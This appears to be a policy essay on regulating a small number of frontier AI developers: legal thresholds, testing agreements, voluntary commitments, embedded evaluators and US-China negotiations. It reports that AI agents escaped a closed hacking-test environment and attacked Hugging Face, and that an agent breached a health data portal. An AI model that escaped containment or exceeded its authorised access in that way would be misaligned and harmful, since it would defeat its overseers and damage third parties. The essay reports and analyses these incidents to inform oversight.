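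Missing Birch would be a serious failure, because a firm that spends $1.2 billion a year on research may have methods that get far more out of each calculation. Suppose it starts a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. California would treat it as a frontier developer but keep it in the lower tier, since its revenue is a tenth of the required $500 million. The FRONTIER Act would count it as a large developer, provided its revenue over three years exceeded $50 million. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, defended the link to research investment as a way to target a handful of companies and spare start-ups. But a laboratory with $5 billion and no product would stay in the lowest tier because it has no revenue.

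The rules are harder to apply to Cedar. If it had downloaded an open-weight model that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and fine-tuned it with another 10²⁴, the total would pass the American thresholds. But California's definition covers a developer that itself used, or intends to use, that much compute, so Cedar would probably still not be covered. The FRONTIER Act's wording is less clear, and Cedar's lawyers would find it harder to argue that the company is exempt.

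The federal bill's emergency powers do cover distillation. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90. Unless the order specified otherwise, it would also apply to models later trained, in substantial part, on the suspended model's outputs. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them, so an independent firm like Cedar could probably carry on.

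A regulator may have more success working through the developer of the stronger model. If that model is closed, its developer can look for accounts that copy outputs in bulk and shut them down. A spending threshold that covers only the largest developers would miss Cedar, and one low enough to include it would also cover thousands of harmless companies.

### Signs that a trigger has gone wrong

The clearest warning sign is a model that the law doesn't cover performing as well as models it does cover, as Kimi K2.5 did. A cluster of models just below the threshold would suggest that developers are designing models to avoid it. Under a spending trigger, the equivalent would be developers moving research into companies they claim not to control. Under a capability trigger, a regulator should worry if developers start publishing fewer tests.

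A compute threshold can also cover too many models. JD Supra cites a projection of around 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by the beginning of 2030. A regulator can still supervise each firm individually if ten firms build those 200 models, but probably not if a hundred do. The number of covered firms per inspector is therefore a better warning sign than the number of models.

Regular reviews of the thresholds help only if they can lead to lower thresholds as well as higher ones. California's Department of Technology has to review the definitions every year and recommend changes. The FRONTIER Act would require a review at least every two years, but officials could only raise the thresholds. They could exempt firms as large training runs became common, but if better algorithms made a model of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP dangerous, they would have to wait for Congress to extend the rules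 to it.

### The FRONTIER Act after the elections

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the draft defined large frontier developers by annual revenue of at least $500 million, which would have covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The draft would also have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that the union federation AFL-CIO and the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the override.

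The version introduced in July has a narrower override. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets of the override. States would keep their general laws, their rules for companies that use AI and their protections for children.

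*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined bill could reach the House floor in December. The elections changed the bargaining. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 House seats to 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would require more incident reporting and add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

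On 19 November, Trahan also proposed replacing the override with a federal floor, under which stricter state laws would remain in force. She had not released the full text when Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) appeared ten days later. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have published an outline of their own bill, so Trahan's may not be the only one before the new Congress. Any bill not passed before the old Congress ends in early January must be reintroduced.

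Democrats can't easily pass a federal floor without Republican support. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and the president can veto what passes. In March the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which is hard to reconcile with a law that leaves the strictest state rules in place. But Republicans in Congress have not always supported overriding state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

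In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, argues for consistent rules across all 50 states. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed rise in AI adoption, and the estimate concerns state AI laws in general. That makes it weak evidence about audits of ten frontier developers, which can afford to comply with several sets of rules.

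Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the same panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, accepted a federal role in catastrophic risk but opposed a three-year block on state action, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Keith also reports Schruers's warning that states may define AI products differently. This is the more serious problem for frontier developers, because if states count synthetic data differently, the same model could be covered by California's law but not New York's.

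A federal floor would not settle such disagreements. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that it also raises the question of who decides whether a state law is "more protective". For example, a state might cover every model above 10²⁵ FLOP but require only a yearly report. That law would cover Birch, which the federal bill misses, but require less of Alder than the federal bill does. Congress could avoid part of this dispute by setting a common method for counting compute and spending and letting states choose their own thresholds and duties.

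## Testing agreements and voluntary commitments with a few firms

No federal law yet requires American developers to hand over unreleased models for testing, and Britain has no such law either. Both governments rely on agreements instead, which is practical because there are few enough firms for officials to deal with each one directly.

### How a testing agreement works

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after release. OpenAI had already offered the institute early access to its next model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. The institute became CAISI in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers "super intelligence"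 to "artificial intelligence". Britain's AISI has similar arrangements with leading developers.

Government testers don't need an agreement to examine a model that anyone can buy or download, but an agreement lets them start before launch and see things that customers don't. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that outside testers of its o3 model included both government institutes. They received early checkpoints (saved versions of a model still in development) and the final candidates for launch. Early checkpoints give testers more time but are less like the public version than launch candidates are.

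Testers also learn more if the developer removes a model's safeguards, because a model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested a "railfree" version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and could read the model's raw reasoning. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

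The public may learn even less from the testing scheme that President Trump ordered the same month. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the order directed the National Security Agency to develop a classified test of hacking ability. The agency would set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and goes to the government for review before release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalised the scheme in August and kept it voluntary.

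Just Security's main criticism is that a voluntary scheme can't bind "the developer who would rather not be bound". At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, for example, leading developers agreed that governments should test their models before release. Nearly six months later, Politico reported that most had still not given Britain's AISI pre-release access. AISI could not penalize them. Even a willing developer may be unable to cooperate, as when the Trump administration blocked access for testers outside the United States.

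CAISSI, the American testing body, had stopped publishing its safety assessments by August 2026, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*. It hired a director in April who lasted only days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that the White House recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. In October CAISSI helped publish guidance asking developers to voluntarily report incidents during AI training and testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, but this guidance doesn't tell the public how any particular model performed.

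CAISI's budget is $10 million a year. METR, a private nonprofit, announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it may now be better able than the US government to examine American models. A regulator with so little money may be unable to examine even a few developers.

### Promises to the White House, in Seoul and in Brussels

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained the same eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and nine more companies joined later. The companies promised, among other things, to let outsiders test their models before release and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. Because the administration had only seven firms to persuade, it could get the main developers to accept one text without going through Congress. But the administration had no inspector to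 check whether companies kept their promises and no penalty for those that broke them.

The promises that 16 companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 were more demanding. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework stating which risks it considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model at all if it couldn't keep those risks below set limits. This time the signatories included a Chinese firm, Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), alongside the American developers. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in February 2025, but xAI had only a draft by then. Each company chose its own limits and judged for itself whether it had reached them.

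The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is backed by a law. In *The Week in AI Governance*, Mowshowitz listed Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Cohere among the companies that had committed to sign, with Microsoft likely to follow. xAI accepted the safety chapter but rejected the others, objecting especially to the copyright provisions. Meta refused to sign.

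Meta refused to sign the code, but it still has to comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply, while those that refuse have to show it some other way. The European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The small number of developers made it easier to negotiate a detailed code, but the Commission's leverage over them comes from the fines and the size of the European market.

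### Scoring the promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had made the 2023 commitments. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and gave credit only for conduct companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83 per cent, and the average was 52 per cent. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

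A zero here doesn't prove that a company left its weights unprotected, because a company with excellent security might keep quiet about it, which is sometimes sensible. Another might score well by describing precautions that its engineers ignore. The average also includes firms such as Salesforce that are nowhere near the frontier, so it is a poor guide to how the leading developers behave. The study is better evidence that the promises were too vague to check and that nobody had required the companies to report on them.

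Other scores measure openness, including about information the White House commitments didn't cover. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, for instance, gives OpenAI zero for not naming its main sources of licensed data.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers can also change a commitment before they have to act on it. Anthropic's safety policy used to commit the company to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the version that took effect in February 2026, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had similarly reserved the right, in April 2025, to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

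Anthropic's reasoning has some force, because if one careful developer stops and its rivals continue, the world may get the same dangerous model a few months later from someone less careful. But that reasoning also makes the promise weakest when competition is closest, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

Promises that depend on what other firms do are easier to keep when there are few firms, because each can watch the rest. If each firm independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its safeguards, the chance that all of them do is about 73 per cent with three firms and 35 per cent with ten. In practice the chances aren't independent, because under policies like Anthropic's and OpenAI's, one firm's decision to drop its safeguards gives the others a reason to follow.

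### The Hugging Face attack and the White House Accord

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of about 1,200 AI agents, models that act on their own over many steps, in what should have been a closed environment. The agents got out, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. About 95 per cent of them ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model.

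Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit then investigated at OpenAI's offices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site, after an initial offer of two. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, so each investigator would have had to read almost 3,900 a day to cover them all between them. They instead left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers.

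In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the attack when he proposed that developers slow down together. As a first step, he wanted every frontier developer to host embedded evaluators, who are outside testers with continuing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, examine how it trained its models, and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September.

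Seventeen days later Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which include the five largest users of AI compute. The accord fits on one page and lists four layers of controls and audits, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains:

- The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities during training and use, and ensures that they don't break into other systems.
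- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and gets problems fixed.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both and oversees the repairs.

Trump could get all six companies to sign the accord in one day because there were so few of them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had both joined the 2023 commitments. Chinese developers and France's Mistral did not sign the accord either.

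### Judging the accord like an investment deal

A former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) offers a stricter standard in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. CFIUS reviews foreign investments for security risks, and the law requires any conditions it negotiates with a company to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

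An effective agreement makes companies do something they would not otherwise do. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* finds that the accord's four layers add little to what frontier developers had already promised. The accord may still have some effect on a signatory that had never planned to bring in outside evaluators, or on a board that had left safety to the engineers.

The former CFIUS official points out that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. Nobody can verify this by inspecting a company, because the statement remains true even if the company does nothing. The signatories used "will" for one commitment, to meet regularly and set standards. An outsider could at least check whether those meetings happen. Competition law is an obstacle to rivals discussing the pace of development, however, and Amodei has asked for a waiver.

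Monitoring is just as weak. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, and a company's reports go to its own directors. A government official would have to rely on Meta to find out whether the third layer worked there. Head Topics notes that the administration has not specified how it will monitor the accord.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so it also fails the test of enforceability. CFIUS negotiates from a much stronger position because the president can block an investment on its recommendation. The White House could have gained similar leverage by linking the accord to export licences or public contracts.

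Even a one-page agreement written to the CFIUS standard might state that a company "shall" give a named evaluator access to every training run above a certain size, that the evaluator will report to the government within 30 days, and that each day's delay costs $1 million. The accord's signatories left open the possibility of binding requirements, writing that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law.

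### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had begun work inside the company. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Earlier in the year, METR had reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports mostly from documents, including written answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Working inside the company should make it easier for METR's staff to spot questions nobody had thought to ask.

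OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four outside organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will look for signs that models undermine human control. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

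| Evaluator and host | Team or duration | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Early stage | Review of the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve |
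| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions; what staff say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from December 2026 | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

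Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can interview.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most serious restriction on Transluce. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal model. If Transluce found a similar danger in such a model this winter, it could tell a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the public. A government would learn about it only if an insider chose to share it.

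Evaluators have some protection against undisclosed interference. METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions without revealing the redacted material. Transluce will list the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Readers can then tell a clean result from one the evaluator could not check properly.

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Some evaluators work on other terms, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Payment is only one reason to doubt evaluators' independence.

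Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom American regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A bank can't remove its supervisor after a bad report, because the supervisor has legal authority to be there. Embedded evaluators can still find problems that outside testers would miss, but the developer's managers decide whether to act on the findings.

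### When a broken promise becomes deception

US consumer law gives some voluntary promises legal force. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. Under the commission's long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and matters to their choices. The commission has used this rule against companies that broke their own privacy policies. A first case usually ends with an order to change the company's practices, and the company faces large fines if it violates the order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the commission accused it of breaking such an order.

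Suppose a developer tells hospitals that an outside laboratory tests every model it sells, and then sells them an untested one. The claim is specific and false, and a hospital might well have relied on it. A case over Altman's pledge would be much harder to win, because OpenAI could reply that the first phase has only just begun. A case over the accord would be harder still, because the commission would have to prove that a company did not hold the beliefs it stated.

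Companies can therefore reduce their legal risk by promising less or by making vaguer promises. A legislature can prevent this by requiring a specific plan and holding the company to it, as California does for large developers under SB 53.

On 30 September 2026, the day after the accord, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case goes ahead, the state can ask the court to make OpenAI produce internal records, including some it would never have shown an invited evaluator.

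## International agreements when few states matter

California can sue OpenAI, but it has very little power over Moonshot or Alibaba. A rule that binds both American and Chinese developers needs the consent of both governments. Nearly every frontier developer has its headquarters in the United States or China, so an agreement between the two governments would cover almost the whole frontier.

### Why small groups find it easier to cooperate

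The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When nobody can be excluded from a benefit, such as clean air, each member of a group is tempted to let the others provide it. Members of a large group can do this unnoticed because each contribution is so small. In a small group, everyone notices when a member doesn't contribute, and one member may gain so much that it would provide the benefit even if no one else contributed.

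Suppose a programme of safety research costs $10 billion a year and produces benefits of $60 billion, shared equally among the states involved. With twenty states, each gains $3 billion, so none would fund the programme alone. With two, each gains $30 billion, so either would fund it even if the other paid nothing.

The political scientist Kenneth Oye applied similar reasoning to governments in the 1980s. He argued that having more states involved makes it harder to find common interests, detect cheating and punish a cheat without hurting everybody else. If every state has to monitor every other, n states form n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs. Two states form 1 pair, five form 10 and twenty form 190. A shared inspectorate would cut the 190 to 20, because each state would deal only with the inspectors.

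But restraint differs from research, because if the United States slows its developers down and China doesn't, the United States loses ground and someone may still build the dangerous model. Duncan Snidal, another political scientist, also pointed out in 1991 that cooperation can be especially hard between only two states. When a government cares about staying ahead, anything its only rival gains from a deal is a reason not to sign it. With five states, a government that turns down a good deal with one rival risks falling behind the others.

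### Why two rivals may still fail

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows what cooperation between two rivals depends on. Each year, two states choose whether to respect a limit on AI development or secretly exceed it. Each gets R if both respect the limit and P if both exceed it. A state that cheats alone gets T, which is more than R. If one state cheats, the other finds out after a year and never cooperates again. Each government values next year's payoff w times as much as this year's, where w is between 0 and 1.

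Respecting the limit forever is worth R ÷ (1 − w). Cheating is worth T in the first year and P in every later year, or T + wP ÷ (1 − w) in total. Cooperation therefore holds if

w ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P).

Suppose two governments play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which cheating on a cooperator pays T = 5, mutual cooperation pays R = 3 and mutual cheating pays P = 1. Cooperation can last if each government values the next round's payoff at least 0.5 times as much as the current one, which a fairly patient government can meet. If cheating wins a decisive lead worth T = 20, that threshold rises to 17 ÷ 19, or about 0.89. Both cases have two players, so having few players does not lower the threshold.

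Whether cooperation holds depends on how large leaders believe T to be. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins SI wins", SI being his term for AI. If a leader means this literally, cooperation is harder to sustain than even T = 20 suggests, because the formula assumes that the victim can push the cheat back down to P. If the winner instead keeps at least R every year afterwards, no amount of patience makes cooperation worthwhile, and the only remedy is to catch the cheat before it wins.

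Faster detection helps in the less extreme cases. If a state can cheat for L years before its rival responds, the condition becomes

w^L ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P).

A government with w = 0.8 would keep the first agreement as long as its rival could respond within about three years. With T = 20, the rival would have to be able to respond within six months. If its inspectors learned of a 90-day training run only when the run ended, the rival would have three months left to act.

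A government can also try to reduce T. Open-weight models have recently trailed the frontier by four to eight months, and if this continues, a secret lead may be worth less than leaders think. The lead would be worth far more if the cheating state could use its new model to speed up its own research and pull further ahead.

### Designs for an agreement

Belfield describes four institutions that would build on one another. The first is domestic regulation, under which governments would eventually approve each frontier training run in advance, as they already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would then set common standards, check that companies follow them and help its members benefit from AI.

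The agency would grow out of the existing network of national testing institutes, and inspections of data centres would come last. Belfield points out that the IAEA also started small. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power stations.

The Secure Chips Agreement would put pressure on states outside it, because members would refuse to sell advanced chips to any country whose rules the agency had not certified. The fourth institution is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and companies would carry out frontier training runs at a few well-guarded sites. It could absorb the remaining private projects and later negotiate with adversaries. The project would not need China's consent, but China would probably respond by putting more money into its own.

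Belfield answers three objections to copying the IAEA for AI. Critics say that governments don't agree about the danger of AI as they did about nuclear weapons in 1957, and Belfield replies that tests of new models will supply the missing evidence. Critics also say that software can't be inspected like uranium, to which Belfield replies that training needs huge, visible data centres. The third objection is that the IAEA has failed, but Belfield replies that most assessments consider it a success. The data centre argument has become less convincing since Kimi K2.5 came close to the frontier with far less compute.

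In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a less intrusive body, modelled partly on the organisation that oversees civil aviation. It would certify national regulators instead of inspecting companies. A government would find this easier to accept than foreign inspectors in its data centres, but the body would learn little about a company that had deceived its own regulator.

Other proposals would limit training itself. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the size of training runs and track AI chips to enforce the limit. Unlike the agency, this treaty could not start with friendly states and add China later, because neither country would stop while the other continued.

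Inspectors may be able to check how chips are used without learning any secrets. In one method Belfield describes, they send a cryptographic puzzle to chips chosen at random. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. If a state secretly used 10 per cent of the chips it had declared idle, and busy chips never answered, inspectors who tested 50 of the declared-idle chips would miss the cheating only 0.5 per cent of the time (0.9⁵⁰). But inspectors can only test chips they know about, so these designs first need a registry of chips.

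| Design | Who must join first | What inspectors verify | What keeps members in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Each state that hosts frontier developers | Risk assessments, safety tests and use of data centres | Companies that refuse oversight can't accumulate chips |
| International AI Agency | States with testing institutes, then China | Companies' compliance with common standards | Shared benefits and assurance that others comply |
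| Secure Chips Agreement | States that control the chip supply chain | Location and ownership of chips | Imports of advanced chips |
| Joint allied project | United States, its allies and leading companies | Work at the shared sites | Access to chips and to the resulting models |
| Certification of regulators | States with large markets | Quality of each national regulator | Trade with other members |
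| Limit on training runs | United States and China | Number, location and use of chips | Fear that the other side would resume |

Chip supplies can provide leverage only over states that need to import chips. The Secure Chips Agreement would therefore provide strong leverage over Brazil or India, weaker leverage over China as Huawei grows, and almost none over the United States.

### Lessons from CFCs and nuclear weapons

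The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. A few chemical companies, mainly in the United States and Europe, made most CFCs. The treaty reflected this concentration by taking effect once 11 states accounting for two thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

The Montreal Protocol worked only partly because few states mattered. American officials estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States far more than it cost, even if no other country joined. The United States was therefore like the member of Olson's group who gains enough from a collective good to provide it alone. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits and was well placed to sell the substitutes. Members banned trade in CFCs with states outside the treaty, gave developing countries ten extra years to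 comply and, from 1990, paid for much of their transition. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

The Montreal Protocol survived the slow detection of a violation. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical used to make insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery. The agreement withstood a delay of about six years because making cheap foam gives nobody a decisive advantage over a rival.

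Nuclear weapons were a much harder problem for governments. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, allowed five states to keep theirs: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The other members promised not to build any and to accept IAEA inspections. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would pursue disarmament. France and China did not join until 1992.

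Nearly every state belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. Many other states could have built weapons and chose not to, though American security guarantees may explain some of those decisions better than the treaty.

Like CFCs, frontier AI has few producers, but the incentives look more like those for nuclear weapons because developers have no substitute that would earn them the same money without the danger. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor model for an agreement between the United States and China, because it mainly restrains states that don't have the weapons. It could guide efforts to stop a third or fourth state from reaching the frontier. If the two countries wanted to restrain themselves, the closer precedents would be the American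 and Soviet treaties that limited missiles. An AI agreement would be harder to verify, though, because satellites could count missile silos, while a trained model is a file that a state can copy and hide.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, both sides agreed to hold another exchange in November and to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The main difference is that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI".

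A warning channel is easier to sustain than a limit on training, because a country gains little by hiding an accident that could be mistaken for an attack. But governments must learn of incidents before they can share them. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says both countries would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on how bad an incident must be before one government tells the other. So far, only state laws require such reports in the United States.

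Chinese officials seem to have had similar questions in mind. The account 玉渊谭天, which is linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people involved in the negotiations. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists possible topics for the November talks, including a common definition of "major risk", deadlines for reporting and consequences for failing to report. The two governments might agree on a definition soon, but agreeing on consequences would be much harder, since neither has offered to let the other judge whether it reported on time.

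Bessent set out the American aims on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). The Chinese foreign ministry's more cautious account mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower pledge about nuclear weapons.

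TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the military understanding. The governments also have not said which operations count as major, or whether a commander has to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. In the game, L has no upper limit here, because a state that broke the promise might never be found out. The understanding may still be useful if both armies already want to keep humans in charge, since neither would then have much reason to cheat.

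Trump's position was unclear. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a Brazilian report. After the summit he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as Frudd reports. These statements are compatible if he means that the two countries should adopt parallel national rules without an international agency, but that approach would rule out most of Belfield's plan.

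The US and Chinese governments set 27 November for the next round of their AI dialogue, according to UDN's Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would go much further than a hotline, but neither country would have to fall behind if both imposed the same tests.

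Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may already be close to the limit of what the US-China relationship allows. According to VOA, he explains that the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. An agreement to stop where they are would therefore suit Washington better than Beijing, while Washington would not accept one that let China catch up first. Reporting accidents and sharing test methods avoid this problem because they don't change which country is ahead.

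### What everyone else can do

An agreement between two states would shape AI for all the others. In *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, Görgen (2026) objects that the computing power, models and revenue belong to a handful of companies from two countries, while job losses will be global. If institutions form only in Washington and allied capitals, he expects them to serve "the members of the club" and leave the rest to deal with the consequences.

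According to VOA, Australia's government said that an OpenAI agent had breached a health data portal, but the new warning channel connects only Washington and Beijing. UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見* reports that Australia and China agreed in November to set up their own dialogue on AI safety, governance and applications. This gives Australia a way to raise concerns with China, though OpenAI is an American company.

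Middle powers, states with some economic weight but no frontier developers, could gain more leverage by acting together. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa, along with EU members, admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies accept pre-release tests and independent audits. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises their proposal, which also includes shared testing facilities and a common system for reporting incidents.

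Suppose a developer earns $500 million a year in each of ten countries, and a set of tests would cost it $1 billion a year, mostly through delayed releases. No country acting alone can make the developer comply, because leaving that country's market would cost less than running the tests. If all ten require the tests, refusing would cost the developer $5 billion a year, so it complies. Seven countries could leave the group and the developer would still have $1.5 billion at stake. If an eighth left, the remaining $1 billion would only equal the cost of the tests, and the developer would have little reason to continue them.

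Developers can encourage such departures by offering early access or a new data centre to the first country that drops the requirement. The US government can do the same with tariffs or access to chips. Members would therefore need a way to compensate each other, such as the Montreal Protocol's fund, or a penalty for leaving that outweighs what a developer would offer. The European Union would find it easiest to start because its members already share laws and a large market.

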